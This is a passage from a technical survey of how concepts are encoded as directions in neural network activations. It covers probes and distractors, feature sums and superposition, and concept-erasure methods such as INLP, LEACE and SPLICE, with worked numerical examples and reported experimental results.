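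More recently, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, learned both directions together from unlabelled images and named the concepts afterwards. The decoding direction shows where in an image a concept such as sky or fur is present. Moving h along the encoding direction shows how the prediction responds to more of that concept. Mapping how much the concept contributed to the prediction at each location requires both directions, because they multiplied a measure of this response by the decoded value there.

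### Features that travel with the concept

A probe can give weight to a distractor unrelated to the concept because the distractor helps cancel noise. It may also rely on other features that correlate with the labels. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even when the concept's own features already give 100% accuracy.

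Their proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary between the classes to the nearest training example. (Under mild conditions, logistic regression on separable data ends up at the same solution after enough training.) Take a first coordinate that encodes grammatical number and a second that encodes topic, with these training examples:

- plural: (1, 1) and (3, −1)
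- singular: (−1, −1) and (−3, 1)

A probe that uses only the first coordinate classifies all four examples correctly, with a margin of 1. A probe along (1, 1) also classifies them correctly, with a margin of about 1.41, the largest possible. Training therefore produces a probe that gives topic the same weight as number. That probe misclassifies a plural example at (1, −2) as singular.

The proof depends on the examples nearest the boundary. If the other feature separates those examples correctly, giving it some weight always increases the margin. In this example, the correlation exists only near the boundary, and the difference of means, (4, 0), avoids the error. But the difference of means includes any feature whose average differs between the classes, so it can make the same error on other data.

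Kumar and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models. They trained classifiers not to use a concept, then repeatedly trained a probe for that concept and projected the probe's direction out of the activations. If the probes had found only the concept, the classifiers' accuracy should have stayed the same. In a synthetic task, accuracy fell to 50%, and it fell faster when the concept correlated more strongly with the task in the probe's training data.

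In another task, the classifier had to detect contradictions between sentences, and the concept was the presence of words such as "never". Accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation except zero. Some loss is inevitable when each round deletes another direction, but that doesn't explain why stronger correlations increased the loss.

A probe that relies on topic can still meet the definition, because the definition names a distribution and the probe does predict grammatical number on that distribution. But few people who say that a network encodes grammatical number mean a readout that stops working when the topics change. A stricter definition would require one readout to work on several distributions.

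### A shared direction and a residual

Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, try to find such a readout. Their method, CARE, takes examples from several known settings, which they call environments. It fits one direction w₀ that all settings share and one residual r_z for each setting z, with every residual perpendicular to w₀. The score for an activation from setting z is

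w₀ · h + r_z · h + constant

where w₀ and r_z have length one. For inputs from an unknown setting, the shared direction can be used alone, with its own constant. An optional penalty in training encourages the shared direction to work equally well in all settings.

One of their tests is about grammatical number. The two settings are simple subjects, such as "The grandfather", and subjects with a relative clause, such as "The grandfather that the father visits". In training, 95% of the singular subjects were simple and 95% of the plural ones had a relative clause. A probe could therefore score 95% by detecting relative clauses and ignoring number. The hardest test reversed these proportions, so the same shortcut would score 5%. Accuracies on the reversed test were as follows:

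| Model and layer | Difference of means | Logistic regression | CARE, shared direction only | CARE, with residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 6.0% | 19.2% | 84.5% | 85.9% |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 6.0% | 31.3% | 82.6% | 84.1% |
| Gemma-2B, layer 10 | 6.0% | 9.2% | 68.5% | 12.8% |
| Ministral-3B, layer 10 | 6.0% | 7.2% | 79.4% | 6.1% |

Both standard methods had scored over 92% when the test had the same correlation as the training data, so ordinary test accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Three existing methods for finding a single direction that is stable across settings reached at most 41.5% on the reversed test. The shared direction's results are good evidence that all these layers contain a linear readout of number that stays mostly accurate when the correlation is reversed.

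The residual is less reliable. On Ministral-3B, adding it lowered accuracy to about the level of the relative-clause shortcut. This is probably because the residual can learn which answer is more common in each setting, and that answer is usually wrong once the proportions reverse.

It is also unclear why the shared direction does so well. Karlekar and colleagues repeated the experiment with half of the setting labels flipped, which leaves the labels with no information about the sentences. The shared direction still scored 75.0% on Ministral-3B and 88.0% on GPT-2, compared with 77.6% and 83.5% with correct labels. So the advantage in this task can't depend on correct labels for which sentences had a relative clause. Something else in the training procedure must produce it, but the experiments don't isolate what.

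The perpendicular split is partly a convention, because any direction fitted to one setting can be split in exactly one way into a multiple of w₀ and a perpendicular remainder, by the same arithmetic as for h and u. Karlekar and colleagues prove that CARE can recover the true shared direction under stronger assumptions, including that the settings' deviations really are perpendicular to it and cancel out in a suitable weighted sum. With only two settings, the deviations would have to be exact opposites.

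In these experiments too, the direction that read number less accurately was much better at changing it. The difference of means read number with 6.0% accuracy, and CARE's shared direction with 84.5%. At layer 10 of GPT-2, under the reversed correlation, steering with the difference of means changed the number, making the original verb form only 0.31 times as likely as the opposite one. With CARE's shared direction, the original form stayed 11.2 times as likely.

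The signal and distractor model could explain this. With these training proportions, the difference of means is roughly the step for number plus 0.9 times the step for a relative clause. The relative-clause component can make the readout inaccurate while the number component still moves h from singular to plural. The pattern didn't hold on Ministral-3B, where both directions changed the verb, or on Gemma-2B, where neither did.

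## Definition by adding up feature vectors

The signal and distractor model writes an activation as one concept plus whatever else varies. The definition by sums gives everything else a name too. It treats h as a sum of fixed vectors, one per feature, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present in the input x:

h = z₁(x) a₁ + z₂(x) a₂ + … + z_m(x) a_m

Here z_i(x) is the strength of feature i. It might be 1 if a text mentions a cat and 0 if it doesn't. The vector a_i is the feature's encoding vector, which in this section can have any length. A direction u encodes a concept if the concept's vector in the sum points along u. Garg and colleagues call this property linear representation.

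If the property holds, switching feature i from 0 to 1 while leaving the others unchanged moves h by exactly a_i from any starting point. The definition therefore implies the strict version of constant differences, where even the length is constant. It also requires the listed features to account for all of h, so we can't check it for grammatical number alone.

Without limits on the features, every activation of every network fits the definition, because the d entries of h can serve as the features and the d axes as their vectors. The definition can rule something out if the features are properties of the text chosen in advance, or if only a few features are allowed to be active at once.

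### Reading a feature back

Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility. A feature is linearly accessible if some decoding vector b_i keeps b_i · h within ε of the feature's strength, z_i, on every input in a stated set. This is stricter than requiring a good linear probe, which only has to put most inputs on the correct side of a threshold.

Earlier work often treated the two properties as equivalent. Putting the sum into the dot product shows why they differ:

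b_i · h = z_i (b_i · a_i) + Σ z_j (b_i · a_j), summing over all j other than i

The first term is the wanted one, and the rest is interference. A readout for feature i picks up feature j in proportion to b_i · a_j. Reading feature i exactly for every combination of features requires b_i · a_i = 1, and b_i · a_j = 0 for every other feature j. These are the two conditions from the signal and distractor model, with every other feature as a distractor. Each encoding vector must therefore be perpendicular to the decoding vectors of the other features. Two encoding vectors need not be perpendicular to each other, because a_i · a_j does not appear in the formula.

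Doumanoglou and colleagues built this condition into the training of their paired directions for vision networks by penalising any decoding vector that was not perpendicular to the other concepts' encoding vectors. They did not estimate distractors outside the list of concepts and used a different training term for those.

### Cat and happy

Garg and colleagues illustrate the point with two features, "cat" and "happy". To put numbers on it, let a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (0.8, 0.6). Both have length one, and their cosine is 0.8. A text about a happy cat has both features at strength 1, so

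h = (1, 0) + (0.8, 0.6) = (1.8, 0.6)

The cat readout must give 1 on a_cat and 0 on a_happy, so it must be b_cat = (1, −1.333). The same reasoning gives b_happy = (0, 1.667). Both readouts correctly return 1 on h. Using a_cat as the readout would give 1.8, because "happy" adds 0.8.

Now try to take "cat" out of h. The usual split projects h onto a_cat, which gives (1.8, 0), and keeps the orthogonal component (0, 0.6). An alternative is to project out the probe's direction. A third option is to decode the amount of "cat" first, which is 1, and subtract that amount of a_cat:

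h − (b_cat · h) a_cat = (1.8, 0.6) − (1, 0) = (0.8, 0.6)

| What is taken out of h | What is left | Cat reading | Happy reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection onto a_cat | (0, 0.6) | −0.8 | 1 |
| Projection onto the direction of b_cat | (1.44, 1.08) | 0 | 1.8 |
| Decoded amount of a_cat | (0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 1 |

Only the last method leaves exactly the activation that a happy text without a cat would have produced. It is an oblique projection, because it moves h along one direction (a_cat) by an amount measured along another (b_cat).

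The perpendicular projection removes too much. It counts the 0.8 that "happy" contributes along a_cat as part of the concept component, so the cat reading drops to −0.8. A neuron in a later layer that already computes b_cat · h would now receive a negative amount of cat from any happy text, with or without a cat in it. By the standard of that readout, the orthogonal component is not always concept-free. It is fine by the standard of a new probe. The component is (0, 0.6) for every happy text, so a probe trained on it could learn nothing about cats unless cats and happiness tend to occur together.

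Projecting out the probe's direction has the opposite problem. It sets the cat reading to 0 but leaves part of the cat feature's contribution in h. That part lies along a_happy, so a text about a cat that isn't happy would now get a happy reading of 0.8.

Oblique removal has a cost too. A perpendicular projection never makes a vector longer, whereas this oblique one turns (0, 1) into (1.333, 1), which has length 1.667. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, prove that no linear map can do better. If it deletes one vector of length one and leaves another unchanged, it must stretch some vector by a factor of at least

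1 / √(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the cosine between the two. For ρ = 0.8 the factor is 1.667, and for ρ = 0.99 it is about 7. Any noise in h can grow by the same factor. If the two vectors are parallel or opposite, no such map exists.

Samanta and colleagues tested the opposite case on 30 small networks that squeeze 16 features into four dimensions, with two of the features pointing in opposite directions. Projecting out the shared direction reduced detection of the target feature to chance, but it also more than doubled the error on the other one, from 0.020 to 0.046. (The least-change eraser did similar damage, which its guarantee allows.)

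### Several directions at once

The same arithmetic works for a longer list. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, use it to steer a language model along several directions that are not perpendicular. Put the encoding vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix U. If none of them is a combination of the others, their method amounts to

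z = (UᵀU)⁻¹ Uᵀ h and r = h − U z

The vector z has one coordinate per feature, and r is the part of the activation h outside the space that the encoding vectors span. Changing a feature means changing its coordinate in z and rebuilding the activation as r + U z, with r unchanged.

The two decoded readings for the happy cat give z = (1, 1). Setting the first coordinate to 0 and rebuilding the activation gives (0.8, 0.6), which is also the result of the oblique removal.

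The order of edits also doesn't matter in these coordinates. Setting both coordinates of z to 0 leaves (0, 0) in either order. With perpendicular projections, the order does matter. Removing a_cat and then a_happy from (1.8, 0.6) leaves (−0.288, 0.384), which again has a component along a_cat, so the second step has partly undone the first. Removing them in the other order leaves (0, −0.48).

Adding a fixed multiple of a_cat gives the same result with or without these coordinates. They help when setting a feature to a chosen level, which is how Ogasawara and colleagues use them. Most of their experiments were on the chat version of LLaMA-2 7B. In one, they tried to make its answers less sycophantic but still warm. Adding both steering vectors in the ordinary way lowered the sycophancy score from 85% to 51.5% but also lowered warmth from 61.5% to 30%. The new coordinates gave the same sycophancy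 score, with warmth at 43%. They also tested five pairs of traits with cosines between 0.62 and 0.87. With the new coordinates, one trait's score varied about 45% less as they changed the strength of the other.

So some interference remains. Ogasawara and colleagues suspect that many of their examples of warmth also contain sycophancy, and vice versa. The method also corrects only for the listed directions. If an unlisted feature has a component in the space they span, that component will appear in z as an amount of the listed features.

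### More features than dimensions

Two features fit in two dimensions without interference. Language models presumably need far more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" to mean representing more features than dimensions. Superposition makes some interference unavoidable, because the m × m matrix of products b_i · a_j has rank at most d and so can't have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

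Superposition is workable if features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, give an example with two features in a single dimension:

h = f₁ − f₂

Suppose h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is 1 on a random 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest, independently of the other. A ReLU outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂, except on the one input in 10,000 where both features are active and cancel out. These readouts explain 99% of the variance in each feature, while the best linear readout explains 50%, however rare the features are.

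The sum holds exactly here, so the features are linearly represented, but no linear readout recovers their values well. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, call this non-linear superposition, and use "linear superposition" for cases where a linear readout is good enough. A poor linear reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

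Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions it takes to store m features if at most k are active at once. Up to constant factors, the answers are:

- Any readout algorithm: d = k log(m/k) is enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements.
- One dot product per feature, with error below ε: d = (k²/ε²) log m is enough.
- One dot product per feature: d must be at least (k²/log k) log(m/k), for a fixed ε that is not too small.

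In all three, the number of features appears only inside a logarithm, so a layer can store exponentially more features than it has dimensions. The extra dimensions that linear readouts need depend on k, the number of features active together. Multiplying k by ten multiplies the required dimensions by ten with the best algorithm, but by nearly a hundred with dot products.

The proof that (k²/ε²) log m dimensions are enough uses random encoding vectors with entries ±1/√d, and reads each feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's encoding vector. In high dimensions, such encoding vectors are nearly perpendicular. If every dot product between two of them is below ε/k, then k active features cause a total interference below ε.

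Garg and colleagues prove the lower limit using the products b_i · a_j rather than the angles between encoding vectors. Many vectors in few dimensions must include some at small angles, but those small angles may do no harm. They show that if d is too small, some readout must receive more than ε/k of interference from each of at least 2k other features. The interference from at least k of those features has the same sign, so an input with those k features active produces an error above ε.

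The same lower limit holds, up to constants, even if features are yes-or-no and each readout only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold, or if a function like ReLU follows the dot product. So the limit also applies to single neurons in the next layer, though not to several layers working together.

The constants matter for real models. With the formula from the proof, a million features, an error below 0.5 and 4,096 dimensions (the width of LLaMA-2 7B), the guarantee covers only four active features, though it holds for every combination of four. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) requires only that the readouts succeed with high probability for one given set of active features and random encoding vectors. About k log m dimensions are then enough. With the same numbers, no noise and a 1% chance of failure, that allows 26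 active features. Neither figure describes a trained network, because its vectors are not random.

Training can make interference useful. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, and their encoding vectors came to point in similar directions. When "December" is in a passage, it therefore raises the reading for "Christmas", which is usually right. This arrangement was most common when the networks had few dimensions or a training penalty on large weights.

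Vompa's example of the downside is "Christmas in July", where the familiar association is misleading. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, found a related pattern in language models. They estimated a direction for each concept separately and used the angles between these directions to predict which combinations a model would get wrong. Models were less accurate when the directions were closer together, both on questions that require two facts in sequence and on recalling facts in different languages.

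This may seem odd, since a_i · a_j doesn't appear in the interference formula. Lu and colleagues propose noise as the explanation. The closer two encoding vectors are, the longer the decoding vectors must be, and the more they amplify noise. For example, b_cat needs a length of 1.667 to cancel "happy". The evidence is a correlation, though, and concepts with close directions may be hard to combine for other reasons.

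### How strange the directions can be

Garg and colleagues also prove that low interference is compatible with very unintuitive geometry. Take nearly perpendicular vectors of length one, c₁, …, c_m, p and q, and set

a_i = c_i + λ p and b_i = c_i + λ q

If the vectors were exactly perpendicular, b_i · a_j would equal c_i · c_j, so every reading would be exact. But with λ = 3, any two encoding vectors have a cosine of 0.9, as do any two decoding vectors. A feature's own encoding and decoding vectors have a cosine of only 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees.

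So two features can have nearly the same encoding direction without interfering, and a probe can be nearly perpendicular to the direction in which its concept moves h. A large component shared by all encoding vectors, like λp here, can make unrelated features look similar.

The definition puts no limit on the length of the vectors, and the strangeness requires long ones. In the example, a_i and b_i both have a length of about 3.2. If no vector is longer than 1 and the readings are exact, then b_i = a_i, because two vectors of length at most 1 can have a dot product of 1 only if they are identical. Then b_i · a_j = 0 means that a_i and a_j are perpendicular, so each feature has a single direction, at right angles to the others. Garg and colleagues prove a graded version, in which longer vectors and larger errors allow larger departures from this arrangement.

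The result bears on a common tool called a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a long list of features from unlabelled activations. It uses one set of weights to read each feature and another to add the features back up, and the two sets often give different directions for the same feature. Researchers have been unsure which set contains the "true" directions. On this account, each feature has both a decoding direction and an encoding direction.

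### When the sum is unique

Any activation can be written as a sum along the neuron axes, so writing activations as sums doesn't by itself identify which features a layer has. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, show that sparsity can identify them. They assume that at most K features are active at once and that strengths are never negative. They also require that no combination of up to 2K encoding vectors comes close to cancelling out, and that the inputs cover every set of K features at sufficiently varied strengths.

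No list that meets the same conditions can reproduce every activation with fewer than K active features per input. Any shorter list needs at least 2K on some inputs, and a different list of the same length needs more than K.

Their informal example is a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. A single word for the pair would be efficient until the person has to describe a tree on its own. That would take two words, one for the pair and one for "no sidewalk", the same number as "tree" and "sidewalk".

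The theorem doesn't show that a real network has such a list, but it leads to the prediction that small sparse autoencoders should find the most common features, and larger ones should find those again along with rarer ones. On two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in autoencoders of size 4,096 had a match in every larger one, up to size 131,072. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For principal component analysis, which finds directions of high variance, the overlap was mostly 0% and never above 15%. This supports a stable core of features, but a sizeable share of what any one autoencoder learns depends on its size or data.

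### When directions have to be perpendicular

Nothing so far requires a_cat and a_happy to be orthogonal. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves that such vectors must be orthogonal if readouts trained on some combinations of concepts are also to work on combinations absent from training.

Their theorem takes a fixed network that turns images into vectors (embeddings), and k yes-or-no concepts, so that there are 2ᵏ combinations. Gradient descent trains one linear readout per concept on the embeddings of some combinations. There are three assumptions:

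- Divisibility: the readouts can tell all 2ᵏ combinations apart.
- Transferability: after training on any permitted set of combinations, the readouts classify all 2ᵏ correctly.
- Stability: any two permitted training sets lead to the same predicted probabilities for every image.

The permitted sets are either all sets of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half the total, or all sets made up of one starting combination and the k combinations that differ from it in a single concept. Under these assumptions, the embedding must be a sum of one vector per concept, and changing different concepts must move it in perpendicular directions. Conversely, embeddings with this structure allow the readouts to generalise.

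The cat and happy vectors show what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose we train a cat readout on three combinations: neither feature at (0, 0), cat alone at (1, 0), and both at (1.8, 0.6). Gradient descent approaches the widest-margin boundary, which is the line where the first coordinate equals 0.5. Happy without a cat, which was not in the training set, is at (0.8, 0.6), so the readout classifies it as a cat. The readout (1, −1.333) would avoid this interference, but training on these three combinations doesn't produce it. If a_happy were (0, 1), happy without a cat would be on the correct side of the boundary.

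With a cosine of 0.4 instead of 0.8, all four possible training sets of three would give correct classifications. Only stability, the requirement of identical probabilities, rules that overlap out. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation and expect it to hold approximately at best.

They then measured how well a sum of one vector per concept value fits the embeddings of existing vision models, including models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. The sum explained 40% to 60% of the variance in the relevant part of the embeddings, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. The average cosine between the directions of different concepts was about 0.1 in these models and 0.32 in an untrained network. Models that fit the sum better were also more accurate on unseen combinations.

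These models partly have the additive, perpendicular structure, and those with more of it tend to generalise better. The theorem is about ideal generalisation, which these models don't achieve. It also assumes that the readouts are retrained many times on top of a fixed network, while in practice developers train the network once, on one dataset. Because the theorem concerns the embedding that a linear readout receives, it doesn't show that earlier layers must have the same structure.

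## Definition by what must be removed

Under the definition by removal, a direction u encodes a concept C if, after we delete u from every activation, no linear readout of what is left predicts C better than a constant guess. If one direction isn't enough, C is encoded by the smallest subspace whose deletion has this effect. This definition requires only activations and labels for C, whereas removing "cat" cleanly in the cat and happy example required vectors for both features.

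In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) call activations that pass this test "linearly guarded". They wanted to stop classifiers from using attributes such as gender when sorting biographies by profession.

### Deleting one probe after another

Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works in rounds:

1. Train a linear probe for C on the activations.
2. Project the probe's direction out of every activation, so that the probe now gives every input the same answer.
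3. Train a new probe on the result, and repeat until no probe beats guessing the most common value.

Each new probe's direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, because the activations no longer vary along those. After n rounds on a two-valued concept, the directions w₁, …, w_n span a subspace called the row space. Everything perpendicular to it is the null space. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, write the split as

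h = h_N + (w₁ · h) w₁ + … + (w_n · h) w_n

The null-space part h_N is the remainder, and the other terms make up the concept component. For the concept of whether a word is inside a relative clause, the concept component spans 8 of the 768 dimensions of BERT, a 2018 language model. The number of rounds is partly a choice, and after 768 rounds the concept component would be the whole activation.

The 2020 experiments began with GloVe word vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues labelled words as male or female by how far their vectors extend along "he" minus "she". Because the labels came from a single direction, a linear probe initially predicted them with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds of removal and 49.3% after 35. Deleting ten hand-picked differences, such as "woman" minus "man", left it at 80.7%. The researchers concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of perpendicular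 directions.

After 300 rounds on BERT's activations for the biographies, the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession had fallen from 0.184 to 0.095, and overall accuracy had fallen from 80.9% to 75.2%.

But the number of rounds is weak evidence about the concept, because it depends on which direction each round deletes. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that deleting a single direction, the difference between the class averages, hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less.

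The earlier example of grammatical number shows why. The singular average was (0, 0), the plural average was (1, 0), and the best probe pointed along (1, −0.8). Deleting the probe's direction moves the plural average to about (0.39, 0.49) and leaves the singular average at (0, 0). The averages still differ, so a new probe can score 59%, down from 80%. Deleting the direction (1, 0) makes the averages equal, and a new probe can do no better than chance.

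### Why equal averages are enough

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues proved that the averages are all that matters for linear erasure. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average activations for the two values of C. These three statements are equivalent:

- No linear readout has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss.
- Every coordinate of h has zero covariance with C.
- μ₁ = μ₀.

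A loss is a penalty for wrong predictions, such as squared error. It is convex if the loss at the average of any two scores is never more than the average of the losses at those scores. The usual losses for training probes are convex.

The proof is short. If p is the share of inputs with C = 1, then

Cov(h, C) = p (1 − p) (μ₁ − μ₀)

so the last two statements are equivalent. Now suppose the averages are equal, and take any readout b · h + c. By convexity, its expected loss within a class is at least the loss from giving every member of that class the class's average score. The average scores are b · μ₁ + c and b · μ₀ + c, which are the same number, so always guessing that number does at least as well as the readout.

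Conversely, suppose Cov(h, C) is a nonzero vector v. Then v · h has positive covariance v · v with C, so a regression of C on v · h has a lower squared error than any constant prediction.

Projecting out a direction u makes the two class averages equal only if their difference, μ₁ − μ₀, lies along u. For a two-valued concept, the theorem therefore implies that the definition selects the difference of means, which is an encoding direction. A probe's weight vector satisfies the definition only if it lies along the same line. For a concept with k values, the differences between the class averages span at most k − 1 dimensions, so erasing a distinction among three languages requires removing at most two.

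Almost any label also satisfies this definition. A two-valued label sorts inputs into two groups with one difference between their mean activations, so removing one direction is always enough to erase the label, even if it is meaningless. Being able to erase gender by removing a single direction is therefore not evidence that the network has a single gender feature.

"Better than a constant guess" means a lower loss here, because the theorem doesn't cover accuracy. Suppose three singular examples have one-dimensional activations of −1, −1 and 2, and three plural ones have 1, 1 and −2. Both classes average 0, yet a cutoff at 0 classifies four of the six correctly. Logistic regression wouldn't find this cutoff, because any nonzero slope would increase its loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives a similar caveat for AUROC, a measure of how well a readout's scores rank pairs of examples.

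### The smallest change that erases

Many maps make the averages equal. The method that Belrose and colleagues introduced, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), chooses the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance between h and its erased version r(h). It searches all affine maps, which multiply h by a matrix and add a constant. The solution is

r(h) = h − Σ^{1/2} P Σ^{−1/2} (h − μ)

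where μ is the average of all activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. (If the activations don't vary in some direction, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse.) From right to left, the formula subtracts the average and rescales the space so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation. The matrix P then picks out the part that lies along the rescaled mean differences. Undoing the rescaling gives the amount to subtract from h.

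For a two-valued concept, all this reduces to

r(h) = h − [b · (h − μ)] m, with b = Σ⁻¹ m / (m · Σ⁻¹ m)

The vector b is the regression readout, scaled so that b · m = 1. LEACE uses it to measure how much of the concept is in h, relative to the average, and subtracts that multiple of the mean difference. The earlier example used the same kind of oblique removal to subtract the decoded amount of "cat" from the representation of a happy cat.

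No other affine map does better. The best map must subtract something of the form D (h − μ), where D is a matrix, because an extra constant would only add to the change. Making the averages equal requires D m = m, so row i of D, written d_i, must satisfy d_i · m = m_i. The average squared change in coordinate i is d_i · Σ d_i, which is smallest under this condition when d_i = m_i b. Putting the rows together gives the formula. Each coordinate changes as little as possible, so giving some coordinates more weight than others wouldn't alter the result.

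The formula measures readings from μ because a reading of zero has no special meaning. The simpler map h − (b · h) m would also make the averages equal. But if the readings averaged 10 for singular and 11 for plural, this map would shift a typical activation by 10.5 times m to remove a difference of one. LEACE leaves an activation unchanged if its reading is average, and changes every other activation so that it has the average reading.

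In the example of grammatical number, with equally common classes, μ = (0.5, 0), m = (1, 0) and b = (1, −0.8). For h = (2, 1), the reading relative to the average is 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, so LEACE returns (1.3, 1). The alternatives compare as follows:

| Operation | (2, 1) becomes | Averages equal? | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project out the direction of b | (1.27, 1.59) | no | 0.52 |
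| Project out m | (0, 1) | yes | 1.50 |
| Project out m, measuring from μ | (0.5, 1) | yes | 1.25 |
| LEACE | (1.3, 1) | yes | 0.61 |

LEACE replaces the first coordinate with 0.5 plus 0.8 times the second, which is the best estimate of the first coordinate from the second. Perpendicular projection discards the first coordinate.

### Same erasure, different remainders

The guess adds no information, since anyone with the second coordinate could calculate it. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves a general version of this. If two projections delete the same subspace, and we train a new linear classifier on the output of each without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the two classifiers make identical predictions. The choice between perpendicular and oblique removal matters if the classifier is regularised,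 or if the later layers are not retrained, as in an intervention on a language model.

Their own method, SPLICE, uses this freedom to protect a second property y, such as a person's profession. In the two-valued case it subtracts [β · (h − μ)] m, where β satisfies

β · m = 1 and β · Cov(h, y) = 0

and otherwise changes h as little as possible. These are the equations for an exact readout in the signal and distractor model, with y as the distractor. The covariance between the activations and y stays exactly the same. No such β exists if m and Cov(h, y) are parallel.

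Holstege and colleagues tested the methods at the last layer of several Llama models, using prompts such as "the plumber wanted that". Each profession had two scores for its link to the male gender. One was for stereotype, which separates "plumber" from "nurse", and the other for fact, which separates "waiter" from "waitress". They erased the stereotype score, tried to preserve the factual one, and estimated how much a one-point rise in each score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she":

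| Model | Eraser | Stereotype | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | none | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| | perpendicular projection | 0.80 | 5.90 |
| | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| | SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | none | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| | perpendicular projection | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| | SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three erasers removed most of the stereotype's effect (a value of 1 means no effect). Their impact on the factual effect varied widely, and perpendicular projection damaged it most. SPLICE preserved a covariance but still changed the models' behaviour, strengthening the factual effect in one model and weakening it in the other. Holstege and colleagues add that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers, and that they have no theory of when preserving the covariance helps.

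### What equal averages leave behind

Linear erasure can leave a concept fully readable. In the earlier example with digits, two images of a 2 had activations (0, 0) and (0, 4), and two images of a 3 had (1, 3) and (1, 1). The mean difference is (1, 0). Projecting it out leaves only the second coordinate, which is 0 or 4 for the 2s and 3 or 1 for the 3s.

Both classes now average 2, so the digit is linearly erased. But one digit's values are always 2 away from that average and the other's are always 1 away. A network can calculate this distance with two ReLUs and tell the digits apart perfectly.

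Real activations can also keep nonlinear traces of a concept. After INLP was applied to GloVe vectors, a linear probe could no longer recover gender from them, but a network with one hidden layer still did so with 85.0% accuracy. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, which is also nonlinear, scored at chance on the same vectors. One classifier's failure to recover a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is gone.

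Averages can also be equal over a whole dataset but differ within parts of it. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that a probe might be unable to predict gender across all biographies but still be able to predict it among the nurses. In their classification experiments, they therefore trained each round's probe on biographies from a single, randomly chosen profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* treats erasure within each group as a separate condition from erasure overall.

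If we know the true labels, we can perfectly erase a concept for linear readouts by shifting each class by its own amount so that the class averages are equal. EleutherAI warns in *oracle leace*, a blog post on a version of LEACE that uses the labels, that these shifts can increase the information available to a nonlinear readout.

For example, suppose singular activations are 0 or 1 equally often, and plural ones are 0 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. No readout can be right more than 62.5% of the time. Subtracting each class's average turns the singular values into −0.5 and 0.5 and the plural ones into −0.75 and 0.25. Each value now occurs in only one class, so a readout can always identify the class. Ordinary LEACE avoids this problem because it applies the same map to every input.

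### Erasing nonlinear traces

The stronger condition requires r(h) and C to be statistically independent, so that no readout of any kind can predict C from r(h) better than a guess made without r(h). Some methods that aim for independence still split h into two subspaces, and others don't.

In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) keep the split and train an orthogonal projection to make the whole distribution of activations, not just the average, the same for each value of C. The user chooses how many dimensions to delete, and deleting more also erases more of the other information in the activations. Because the training only approximately matches the averages, they recommend applying an orthogonal version of LEACE first.

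*Shielded Representations* (2023) describes a nonlinear relative of INLP. In each round, a small neural network learns to predict C, and the method then moves each activation towards the network's decision boundary. The direction of the move is the network's gradient at that activation, so it varies between inputs, and the method doesn't identify a single direction for the concept. If the network is replaced with a linear probe, the gradient is the same everywhere and the method becomes INLP.

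For a long time, such methods left a good deal of information about the concept in the activations. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tried several nonlinear classifiers on BERT activations from which gender in biographies or dialect in tweets had been erased, and kept the best score. With the most thorough of the earlier methods, that score was still 8 to 12 points above chance on the original BERT and 12 to 14 points above chance on versions fine-tuned for a task.

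The paper's own method, Obliviator, brought accuracy at predicting C down to about chance. It trains a series of nonlinear encoders to minimise a general measure of statistical dependence on C, while keeping information about the original activation and, if labels are available, about the task. An older approach, which maps activations into a richer feature space and erases C linearly there, fell short because it protects only against readouts that are linear in that space.

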